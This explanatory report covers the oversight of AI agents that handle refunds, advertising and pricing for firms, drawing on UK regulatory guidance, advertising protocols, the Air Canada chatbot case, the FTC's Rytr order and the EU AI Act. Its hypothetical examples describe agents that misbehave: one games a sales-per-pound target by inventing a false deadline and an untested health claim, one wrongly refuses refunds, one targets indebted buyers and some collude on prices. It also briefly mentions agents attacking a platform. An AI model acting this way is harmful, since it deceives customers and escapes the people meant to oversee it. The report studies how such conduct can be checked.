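# Oversight of autonomous AI agents that deal with consumers on behalf of firms

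## What AI agents do for firms, and what changes when no one approves each step

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal without instructions for each step. It acts through other software, such as a payment system, a customer database or an advertising platform's ordering system. Firms have begun to use agents in their dealings with the public. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, lists four jobs that a business might give an agent: answering customers' queries, processing refunds, recommending products and managing marketing campaigns. An agent might also set prices. In all of these jobs, a person at the firm used to approve each action or write the rule that produced it. Once nobody does either, the problem of oversight is to decide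 who should check an agent's actions, when, and with what power to stop or undo them.

The harms at issue are deception, manipulation, misinformation and discrimination, all of which human sales staff caused before AI agents existed. Deception causes a false belief through a statement or omission that the speaker has the information to correct. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, with or without false statements. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. Discrimination here means making worse offers, or none, to people of a particular race, sex, age or similar group.

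### Agents, chatbots and rules

When a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot produces text, while an agent can look up the order, classify the parcel as lost, send a replacement and close the complaint. In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA similarly distinguishes today's chatbots, which mostly generate responses, from agents, which also select the next step and carry it out. Many assistants can search the web, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, points out in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), but searching alone does not make them agents. An agent uses what it finds in a repeated cycle of planning and acting.

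The contrast with older advertising automation is less obvious, because software has bought advertisements for years. That software typically follows rules written by someone at the firm, such as raising a bid by 10% whenever more than 2% of viewers click, and it applies them the same way every time. An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps, which can differ from day to day. The CMA adds that agents may judge when to act and when to seek confirmation. This matters a good deal for oversight, because in some designs the agent also decides whether to ask a person.

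The DRCF defines agents more broadly, as any algorithmic system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, including recommender systems without a language model. By that definition, firms have used agents for a long time.

Usually one company, the developer, builds the model or the agent, and another, the deployer, uses it in its business. A personal agent acts for a consumer, for instance by comparing energy tariffs or cancelling a subscription. The main worry about a personal agent is that it secretly serves somebody else. That worry does not arise with a retailer's refund agent, because it works for the retailer. The customer can expect it to follow the law and the retailer's terms, but not to take the customer's side. Some services blur the distinction between the two kinds of agent, such as a price-comparison firm whose agent looks for deals on a customer's behalf.

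Agents also differ in how much they do alone, and the DRCF describes five levels. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps and leaves a person to carry them out. An "operator" handles a bounded job from end to end once someone authorises it. A "collaborator" starts work unprompted but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages its own resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and described the two highest levels as still largely theoretical.

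### One campaign, from brief to revision

A hypothetical mattress company has £40,000 to spend on advertising over six weeks. Its marketing manager gives an agent the budget and tells it to make as many sales as possible while spending no more than £80 on advertising per sale. If the agent spends the whole budget at exactly £80 per sale, the company sells 500 mattresses.

The agent first writes forty versions of the advertisement. Previously, a copywriter wrote the drafts, the manager chose among them, and a lawyer read any that mentioned health. One of the forty versions promises relief from back pain. The agent drew the phrase from a few customer reviews that mention backs, but nobody at the company has tested the claim.

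Next the agent picks audiences, such as people who have just moved house, people who resemble past buyers, or people who have been reading about back pain. A media planner used to make this decision and could explain it if anyone asked. Then the agent buys space on news sites, in videos and in podcasts. Buying was already partly automatic before agents, because software had long set the price of each showing of an advertisement, but a person still decided which sites to use and how much to commit, and signed the order.

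By the second morning, versions with the line "offer ends tonight" are selling twice as well as the rest, though the offer does not end that night. The agent shifts money to those versions, drops the weakest ones and writes a dozen more like the best sellers. An analyst would once have brought these figures to a weekly meeting, where someone might have asked about the deadline. There would be six such meetings in six weeks, whereas an agent that revises every hour goes through 1,008 rounds.

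Nobody in this story asked for a false claim. The manager made one decision at the start, and no one approved the later decisions that followed from it. *Agentic AI in Advertising* (2026), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, compares the change to the difference between a copywriter, who drafts what the client requests, and a campaign manager, who decides the content, timing and later adjustments alone. It lists jobs that brands can already give to agents, including adjusting advertisements, prices and targeting as results come in, and running influencer campaigns from the first approach to the final payment. It also notes that constantly rotating messages makes the traditional review before publication hard.

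It is harder to establish how much of this happens today. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that organisations "are using or exploring" such systems to set campaign goals, choose audiences and coordinate work across advertising systems. "Using or exploring" covers both live campaigns and pilots.

### The plumbing: AdCP and ARTF

An agent can buy advertising only if the seller's systems accept its orders, and two technical standards now address this. A coalition of advertising technology, media and buying companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) on 15 October 2025 (Cross-Kovoor, 2025, *Industry Coalition Ushers in Age of Agent-to-Agent Trading with Ad Context Protocol*). AdCP sets a common format for agents to deal with advertising platforms and each other.

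AdCP's tasks closely match the steps of the mattress campaign. According to the project's task list, an agent can send a plain-language brief and get back a list of available advertising space (get_products), produce the advertisement (build_creative), activate an audience (activate_signal), place the order (create_media_buy) and collect the results (get_media_buy_delivery). The developers' documentation, AdCP (2026), includes a short sample program that searches for space with the brief "coffee brands" and then places an order with a budget of 5,000, to start as soon as possible. The program is a demonstration for programmers, not a recommended practice, but it shows that the basic transaction can go from search to order without a person's involvement.

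Firms that use AdCP can choose to have an agent's actions checked. They register a plan with a total budget, a split between channels and a set of policies, such as rules on alcohol advertising. A separate governance agent compares actions with the plan before the search for ad space and again before the purchase, and approves them, refuses them or sets conditions. A setting called human_review_required sends every action to a person. It is off in the sample plan, which authorises $500,000, but it turns on automatically if one of the chosen policies requires review. The designers still label campaign governance experimental in version 3.0.

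Such a check would stop the mattress agent from overspending. It would catch the back-pain claim only if someone had registered a policy on health claims and the checking system could recognise such claims.

Publishers can also add their own approval step. Prebid, the open-source community that maintains the reference software for sellers of ad space, describes in *create_media_buy* how an order can be held as "pending_approval" until an administrator at the publisher approves it. But that administrator works for the seller and may have little reason to check whether the mattress offer really ends tonight.

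The Agentic Real Time Framework (ARTF) applies later, in the automated auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* puts the time available for bids at 200 to 500 milliseconds, too short for a series of calls to outside agents. The standards body IAB Tech Lab therefore designed ARTF so that one company can run its software on another company's machines. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the host company places its partner's software in a sealed container with no internet access and passes it part of the bid request. The software proposes small changes, such as adding the viewer to an audience segment or altering a bid, and the host chooses which to apply. IAB Tech Lab declared version 1.0 final on 12 August 2026.

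Much of the software in these containers is probably plain pricing software, not an agent in the sense used above. The framework still matters for oversight because no person can approve anything in a fifth of a second. People can set limits beforehand and read records afterwards, but the records may be incomplete. PPC Land reports that hosts need not disclose which changes they rejected, and that by design neither side inspects the decisions made inside the container.

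### Service, refunds, recommendations and prices

Campaigns are the most elaborate use of agents, but customers are more likely to notice an agent when an order goes wrong. The DRCF describes a hypothetical retailer whose agent recommends products, answers complaints, books deliveries, arranges returns, starts refunds, and applies loyalty discounts and personal offers. The agent acts alone within preset policies and spending limits, passes other cases to staff, and connects to other agents that adjust prices. The DRCF also gives the real example of the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents together on a single claim for spoiled food.

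Most firms have been more cautious than the sketch suggests. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) found that businesses were using agents mainly in areas where they could tightly manage scope and oversight, such as customer service, refunds and sales. These agents had limited authority over consumers and often handed off to people.

Figures on adoption mostly count AI of every kind. Kibby's *The ethical use of AI in advertising* cites a 2025 report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP in which 16% of companies used AI for customer interactions and 16% for personalising experiences. Among marketers, 69% had brought AI into their operations, and nearly 20% put more than two-fifths of their budget into AI-driven campaigns. The 16% for customer interactions includes chatbots that only answer questions and programs that only draft emails for staff, so it is better read as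 an upper limit on the use of customer-facing agents in 2025 than as an estimate of it. On agents specifically, Particle News' *UK data watchdog warns agentic AI shopping could arrive within five years* reports second-hand that 49% of 100 major UK retailers surveyed by the law firm TLT were investing in agentic AI, which can mean anything from running a pilot to fully replacing the refund desk.

### Four changes in risk

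An AI agent can act on its own mistakes. Suppose a system treats a shop's 60-day returns period as 30 days. A chatbot would misinform the customer, who might still check the terms or ring the shop, but a refund agent would reject a valid claim made after 30 days and close the case. The CMA expects the most serious errors where agents take financial decisions, change contracts or disrupt a service. Speed makes this worse, because an agent runs through the steps without the pauses a clerk might have taken between them. The DRCF calls this the "bundling" of actions, and it also warns that errors can cascade when one agent's output becomes another's input.

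AdCP addresses part of the problem by requiring a unique key on every request that changes something, so an agent that loses its connection and tries again does not buy the same space twice. But if the agent draws up a new plan, the new order gets a new key and goes through, even if the decision behind it is bad.

An agent can also cause harm while doing well by the measure it was given. The mattress company wanted sales to people who would be glad of the purchase, but it measured sales per pound of advertising. The false deadline raises that number, while any complaints and returns arrive weeks later and appear in another department's figures. Davis+Gilbert argue that agents tuned for engagement or conversion, without limits on risk, can reproduce "dark patterns", designs that trick or trap people into purchases. Their examples include false urgency, fees that appear late and cancellation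 procedures that don't work. This is a lawyers' warning, and they cite no case of an agent doing it. Commission can push sales staff in the same direction, but a salesperson may refuse to lie, and colleagues may overhear a lie.

An agent can also repeat one mistake across every case it handles. If 200 clerks in a refund department share 500 requests a month under a special extended returns policy, a clerk who misunderstands the policy gives two or three customers a month the wrong answer. If a single agent replaces the department and has the same misunderstanding, all 500 customers get the wrong answer. The CMA uses almost this example in its guidance, and tells firms to act especially fast when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable people. But a fault that repeats identically is easier to spot in the records than one clerk's bad habit, and the firm can correct it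 everywhere with one change to the agent's instructions, though the amount of harm it does depends on how soon someone checks the records.

Finally, more companies contribute to each decision. The back-pain claim might come from the model's developer, the software vendor that wrote the agent's standing instructions, the mattress company that set the goal, or the platform that found the back-pain readers. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". UK regulators hold that the deployer remains legally responsible, but the deployer may not have the logs or be able to change the model. According to the ICO, organisations in advertising now depend more on suppliers to learn how their systems work, and they need evidence about data sources and controls beyond labels and contractual promises.

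Even the law does not fully settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. Davis+Gilbert, writing mainly about the United States, call the question unsettled and expect the answer to depend on contracts, the type of harm and the legal framework that a court or regulator applies. In October 2026 the ICO was still collecting evidence on how agents' actions are logged and on who counts as the "controller", the party that data protection law holds responsible (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In TLT's survey of retailers, 45% said responsibility was unclear.

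### Before, during or after the action

A firm that wants people to oversee an agent can involve them at three different moments.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The usual method is an approval gate, a rule that stops the agent at defined actions until a person or another system allows them. The mattress company might place one at every new health claim and at any order above £5,000. The DRCF asks for clear thresholds of this kind. It also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start agreeing automatically. A gate can also be software, like the governance agent in AdCP, which misses any problem its policies don't cover.

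With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. According to the DRCF, many current systems let a user pause the agent or inspect its decisions as they happen. Someone at the mattress company could watch the campaign and stop it when "offer ends tonight" appears for a second day. This avoids the delay of approving each step, but it depends on the person noticing the repeated claim, and the first day's customers will already have seen the advertisement.

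In review after the fact, someone examines what the agent has already done, usually by checking a sample. This cannot prevent the first harm, but it can reveal patterns that no single decision would show, such as an audience that has drifted towards one age group. It also lets the firm pay refunds that the agent wrongly refused.

People do not always distinguish between these terms. The CMA tells firms to have "a human in the loop", actively checking that the agent makes correct decisions. In its worked examples, though, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the campaign or the exchanges with customers, but no action needs that person's approval first. This is review after the fact, as defined above. A firm could follow those examples exactly and its agent could still refuse refunds for a week before anyone reads a case.

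This kind of review needs an audit log, a record of what the agent was told, what it was allowed to do and what it did. In AdCP, a firm that requests the log for a campaign plan gets a summary by default and must request the full list of entries separately. The seller of the ad space sees only the entries for its own transactions, not the buyer's overall budget or how it is divided between channels.

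## The view that existing consumer law and company liability are enough

Some argue that new rules on who checks an AI agent's actions are unnecessary because a firm is already liable when its agent breaks consumer law. A firm that expects to pay for a false advertisement has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose its own mix of approval gates, live monitoring and later review. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), holds this view. The UK's regulators make the narrower claim that existing law applies fully to agents, which leaves open whether the law needs additions. Their guidance is the most detailed account of what existing law would require.

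### The case for leaving the law as it is

Consumer law mostly governs what a firm tells its customers, what it charges them and what it refuses them. Someone who buys a mattress because of a false "offer ends tonight" claim has the same complaint whether a copywriter or an agent wrote it. The CMA accordingly tells firms that they answer for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so a retailer cannot redirect a customer's complaint to its software vendor.

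The firm is also well placed to decide how much checking a job needs, because it knows its products, its returns policy and its past mistakes. The mattress company might require a person's approval for every health claim but let the agent change its bids freely, while a bank would probably require approval for different tasks. A single legal rule for both would be wrong for at least one of them. The EU's AI Act nonetheless sets duties in advance for some systems.

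Liability for results also avoids the need to define an agent. The DRCF counts old recommender systems as agents and the CMA's description is narrower, so a law specific to agents would have to pick a boundary, and firms near it would have a reason to relabel their software. A ban on misleading customers needs no such boundary because it applies to people and software alike. If a clerk may refuse a refund without a second person's approval, it is hard to see why an agent that makes fewer mistakes should need it.

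The comparison with employees is imperfect because an agent, unlike a clerk, does not fear dismissal. But supporters can argue that a firm has more reason to monitor an agent than a clerk, because it cannot shift any blame onto the agent and so carries the whole risk.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known early case involved the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

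Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

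The ruling does not bind other courts. It also rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to show that the company did not take reasonable care, so an airline with a good record of testing might have a stronger defence. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the wrong answer, but when an agent refuses a refund, the customer may never learn which rule it applied.

No court appears to have ruled since then on a firm's agent that refused refunds or ran a campaign by itself. Lawyers still debate some basic legal questions. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the question of whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, given that it has no legal personality. The answer could matter when an agent exceeds its limits. If a salesman gives a 40% discount without permission, the firm may still have to honour it if the customer had good reason to think he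 had the authority. It is less certain whether the same reasoning covers software. The question matters less for consumer protection, and Bristows agree with the CMA that the business deploying the agent stays responsible.

### The CMA's guidance, duty by duty

In its guidance of 9 March 2026, the CMA advises firms on how to avoid breaking consumer law: they should disclose their use of AI agents, and train, test, monitor and correct those agents. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A court would apply the underlying legislation, chiefly the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans misleading and other unfair commercial practices.

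The CMA does not appear to have changed the guidance since publishing it in March, as the guidance's landing page lists no later update. The CMA did update the page for the companion research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, adding a notice about a joint statement by UK regulators on 30 October.

The CMA says a firm should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, which is narrower than a general duty to label AI. For example, a customer who asks a "sleep adviser" which mattress suits a bad back might trust the answer less on learning that no person gave it, while someone asking for a delivery date probably doesn't care. The CMA also warns firms not to exaggerate what their AI does. But the firm makes the first judgement about whether disclosure matters, and it may prefer the answer that brings more sales.

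The CMA uses "train" broadly, to cover both building a model and giving an agent data and instructions. The agent should respect customers' statutory and contractual rights, obtain any consent that consumer law requires, and avoid misleading people by omission. A firm that buys its agent from a supplier must check that the supplier has dealt with these matters.

The CMA wants firms to test an agent before deploying it and use the results to improve it. It mentions unit tests, which check single pieces of behaviour against a known right answer, and A/B tests, which compare two versions.

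Refunds suit unit tests well. Suppose a shop accepts returns of any unused item within 60 days. Its tests could include a faulty kettle returned on day 20, which the customer may reject under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. They could also include an unused kettle bought online and returned on day 10, when the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let the customer cancel without giving a reason, and an unused kettle bought in the shop and returned on day 45, which only the shop's own policy covers. An agent that applies only one of these rules will fail the other tests before it deals with any customers.

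A/B tests need more care, because the mattress agent settled on its false deadline by running one. They help with compliance only if someone also measures whether the claims are true.

Firms should regularly monitor whether the agent produces the right results, behaves as intended and complies with the law. In the CMA's marketing example, prices should include all unavoidable charges, paid endorsements should be labelled and offers should be genuine. The reviewer should look especially at statements the public sees. In the refund example, the reviewer checks whether decisions reflect the reason for each request and any difference in time limits or amounts due.

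The CMA does not say how often "regularly" means, and a reviewer may miss the error. A supporter of existing law would reply that the firm should decide how often to review, since it pays for the mistakes.

The CMA says that when an agent goes wrong, the firm should quickly change the agent's prompts or workflows. Its marketing example is an agent that does not consistently make influencers label their paid endorsements. Acting too slowly can itself put the firm in breach. The corrections the CMA describes all concern the agent's future behaviour, so someone whose refund the agent wrongly refused last month must rely on a complaint, a claim or an order for compensation.

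The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching any of the five duties. A company that sells £50 million of goods a year could be fined at most £5 million.

### Data protection and personal agents

The ICO reached a similar legal conclusion about advertising in November 2026. Its main finding was that agents do not create new data protection requirements. An organisation remains responsible when an agent runs or optimises a campaign, and as automation increases it needs to show "appropriate understanding and oversight" of the systems it builds, buys or uses. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the regulator had already taken this position on AI more generally.

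The ICO adds that agents can change the work needed to meet existing requirements. If the mattress company's agent infers back trouble from what people read, and picks an audience on that basis, the company may be using health data even though it never asked anyone about their health. Health data has extra legal protection as "special category" data, so to comply, the company must first find out what its agent has inferred. If someone withdraws consent to tracking, that choice also has to reach the other companies in the advertising chain.

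Organisations told the ICO that clearer expectations would help them adopt these systems, so even where the law is settled, a marketing manager can be unsure what to ask the agent's supplier for. The ICO will use its findings to develop a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, sets out how existing frameworks apply to personal agents rather than the agents firms use to deal with consumers. The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November, stating what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Eight days later Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, and the CMA (2026) responded that the same consumer protection rules apply to it as to any other product or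 service. The regulators thus apply the same principle to both kinds of agent, but the joint statement adds little about how a retailer should supervise an agent that handles refunds.

### Ferguson's remarks and the Rytr order

Ferguson made the American version of the argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson thought it too early for new laws, but would consider new powers if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient. He also warned against listening only to the established AI companies about how to regulate them. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot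 Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he said that businesses using agents also cannot give up responsibility when something goes wrong.

The comparison fits best when someone gave the order, but nobody told the mattress agent to invent a deadline. Consumer law can still apply to the company, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and a practice can deceive customers without anyone at the company intending it. Other laws are harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm argued before a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws extend poorly to agents, partly because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

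That gap explains some of the American disagreement. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents and Congress is drafting bills. Those doubts are more convincing for an agent that breaks into a computer than for one that misstates a returns policy. A case of the first kind, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI coding platform Hugging Face, made the FTC's own investigation more urgent, though Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

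Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that firms will need records that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is a commentator's forecast of what the FTC will look for, and no rule yet requires such records. If the forecast is right, liability alone could lead firms to keep the logs that others want to make compulsory.

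Ferguson sees a limit to the liability of toolmakers. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could, among other things, draft customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company gave its users the means to deceive consumers, and that offering such a service was itself unfair. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. With Ferguson as chair, the FTC vacated the order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

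The FTC explained its reasoning in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. A supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: when it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when its product is deceptive by nature, and when it knows or has reason to know that a buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself. The product had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known of unlawful use. Ferguson had argued that the old theory would also make pencil and billboard makers liable.

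The unfairness charge failed for a related reason. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC found that the complaint had not adequately alleged any likely injury, or shown that such an injury would outweigh the benefits of being able to write quickly.

An agent's developer is less like a pencil maker than Rytr was. If a vendor's agent writes "offer ends tonight" and places the advertisement itself, the vendor has arguably supplied deceptive marketing material. A vendor that sees the same false deadline across fifty clients' campaigns may also have reason to know about the violations. Both arguments remain open under the Rytr order. But a vendor that sells a general-purpose agent and sees none of its clients' records would probably escape liability, and the mattress company would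 have to use their contract to press it for a safer product. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to do that.

### When supervision pays

Liability leads a firm to supervise only if the expected saving exceeds the cost. In its simplest form, the condition is:

(fall in the chance of a violation) × (chance of detection) × (sanction) > (cost of supervision)

An invented retailer has an annual turnover of £50 million and uses an AI agent to decide refunds. Without supervision, the agent has a 35% chance of committing a serious violation in a given year. A team of reviewers would reduce this to 10% at a cost of £200,000. The chance that an authority finds out about a violation is 10%, and the sanction is £5 million, the largest fine the CMA could impose.

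The expected saving is 0.25 × 0.10 × £5 million = £125,000, so a retailer that cared only about money would not hire the team. If the chance of detection doubled to 0.20, the saving would be £250,000 and the team would be worth its cost. The team breaks even when the chance of detection is 0.16. The law and the maximum fine are the same in both cases, so whether this firm supervises depends on how often authorities find violations.

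The firm might choose something cheaper. Suppose it can pay £40,000 to have someone check a sample of refunds each week, which reduces the chance of a violation by 0.10. The firm would do this because it saves £50,000 even at the lower rate of detection. Supporters of existing law can fairly say that firms have options between full supervision and none. But the firm's savings are a poor guide to how much supervision customers need. If a violation would cost customers £2 million, the full team prevents an expected £500,000 of harm for £200,000, yet the firm still has no financial reason to hire it.

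The condition also leaves out what the firm gains from the error. If the agent wrongly refuses 500 refunds a month at an average of £60, the firm keeps £360,000 a year. Supervision that reduces the chance of this by 0.25 loses the firm an expected £90,000, which raises the real cost of the team from £200,000 to £290,000. Even a 0.20 chance of detection, worth £250,000, is then too low to justify the team. By contrast, the firm wants to stop errors that cost it money whether or not a regulator is watching.

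### The enforcement record

No one knows the chance of detection, since undetected violations don't appear in statistics. The CMA's record gives some idea of how many cases it can take on and how much firms pay. Under the 2024 Act it can decide cases and impose fines without first going to court. In October 2026 the CMA's head of consumer protection reviewed the first 18 months of these powers (Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*). The CMA had opened 20 investigations in all. Since April it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million.

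Twenty investigations is a small number for a whole economy, but it doesn't show what share of violations is detected. Most firms may have done nothing wrong, other bodies also enforce consumer law, and the CMA picks cases where the harm is large or the outcome will influence other firms. One of its priorities is misleading time-limited offers, which would include the mattress company's false deadline.

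Actual penalties can be well below the £5 million in the example. In its three most recent pricing settlements, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, the CMA imposed penalties of just over £6 million in total and secured more than £440,000 for consumers. Together, these sums average about £2.15 million a case. At that figure, the invented retailer's saving falls to about £54,000 if the chance of detection is 0.10 and £108,000 if it is 0.20. The £200,000 team would pay for itself only if the chance were at least about 0.37. The average is a rough guide because these companies differ in size from the retailer and from each other. Still, a firm that plans around the maximum fine is probably overestimating what it will pay.

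Enforcement can also take longer than the sales campaign it concerns. The CMA opened eight online pricing cases in November 2025 and had settled seven by mid-October 2026, which is quick for a regulator but longer than the six-week mattress campaign.

None of the 20 cases, as Cochrane describes them, is about an agent. Most are the eight original pricing cases and five on reviews. The closest to AI is the investigation into Microsoft, opened in July 2026, in which the AI is part of what the company was selling. It concerns how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot.

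This absence is weak evidence either way. Firms have only recently given agents such work, and the CMA's guidance was seven months old when Cochrane wrote. An agent may even have set a price or written a claim in one of the existing cases without being mentioned, since the CMA classifies cases by what happened to customers. But the record cannot yet show that liability makes firms supervise their agents, because no firm is known to have been penalised for failing to do so.

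### Reputation, private claims and audits

One reply is that fines are only part of what a firm stands to lose. Suppose exposure would also cost the retailer £4 million in lost business. Its total loss would be £9 million, and even at a 0.10 chance of detection the full team would save £225,000, more than the team costs. The loss of business might be far larger for a well-known brand and close to zero for a seller that changes its name every few months.

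Reputation also works without a regulator when customers can see the harm, but pressure from customers is weakest when they can't. Someone who gets no refund for a broken kettle knows it and can write a bad review. Someone who hurried to buy a mattress before a deadline may never discover that the deadline was false, and someone the agent never showed a good offer won't know there is anything to complain about.

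Private claims have a similar weakness. *Moffatt* shows that an ordinary customer can win, but it took a formal case to recover less than C$1,000. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 6,000 refunds of £60 in a year and 3% of those customers sue successfully, the firm repays £10,800, plus the cost of handling the claims. A successful collective action for all 6,000 would cost it £360,000 before legal fees. The effect of private law therefore depends heavily on whether customers can sue together and get the records showing that the same fault affected them all.

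Violations may become easier to detect, because an investigator can put the same hundred refund requests to a retailer's agent every week, which would be slow and conspicuous with human clerks. In a March 2026 post quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the CMA says it can use AI "to detect breaches of consumer and competition law at an unprecedented pace and scale". It has not published a figure for how much this raises the chance of catching a violation.

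Audits could raise the chance of detection. If regulators catch one violator in ten and outside auditors expose one in nine of the rest, the chance rises from 10% to 20%, which is enough to make the retailer's team worthwhile in the original calculation. Insurers or large business customers might demand such audits by contract. But the firms most likely to agree are those with little to hide, and an auditor paid by the firm may keep bad news private. Reaching the other firms would require a new oversight rule that makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to report what they find.

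## The view that AI agents need rules of their own

Supporters of special rules for AI agents usually accept that a firm is liable for what its agent does. They object that liability applies after the harm has occurred, and that many of the rules that apply earlier were written for either people making decisions or software that behaves the same way every day.

Their simplest argument is that enforcement is slow. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses twenty refunds a day. The CMA took about eleven months to settle its recent pricing cases, long enough for the agent to refuse about 6,700 valid claims. A rule requiring the firm to test the agent before it dealt with customers might prevent most of these refusals. The CMA already advises such tests but cannot require them.

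Intent matters little in consumer law, but price-fixing is harder to prove without it because competition authorities normally look for an agreement or contact between rivals. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, cites research in which pricing software at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. If two retailers' agents each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, investigators may find no agreement.

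Duties can also go unmet when several companies share responsibility for an agent, which is known as the "many hands problem". For example, the vendor of a refund agent knows the model's weak points and the shop knows its own returns policy, so each can plausibly say that the other should have caught a mistake.

The AI Act is a good test of whether special rules would work better, because it divides duties between developers and deployers in advance and its definition of an AI system covers most agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but is poorly suited to them.

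### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and requires little more than disclosure for most others. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which AI systems are built. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which aims to simplify it and reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The biggest effect of the Omnibus was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

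The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the website Agent Liability EU. Two concern persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, whether as its objective or only as its effect, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

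The reference to effects helps regulators deal with agents. For example, an agent selling sofas on credit might learn to send its offers in the last week of the month, when people who are short of money respond most. Even if nobody told it to look for people in debt, a regulator could rely on the effect. The firm could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" covers a technique that its agent found by itself, although the Act's preamble says that a regulator need not prove an intention to cause significant harm.

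Harm is the more difficult condition. Someone who hurries to buy a decent €600 mattress because of a false deadline has probably lost little, and it is unclear whether small losses to thousands of buyers add up to significant harm. The preamble also says that common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. Article 5 therefore probably applies to the sofa agent, if its customers end up with debts they cannot repay, but not to the mattress campaign.

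Article 50 requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has passed, so the whole article now applies.

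Article 50's disclosure requirement is broader than the CMA's advice that firms disclose their use of AI if it might affect customers' decisions. But Article 50 doesn't require the agent to give correct information. A refund agent can disclose that it is an AI system and still tell a customer that a 60-day returns period ended after 30 days.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, overrule it and halt it with a stop button or similar control. For the agents discussed here, the article does not require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene, may satisfy it.

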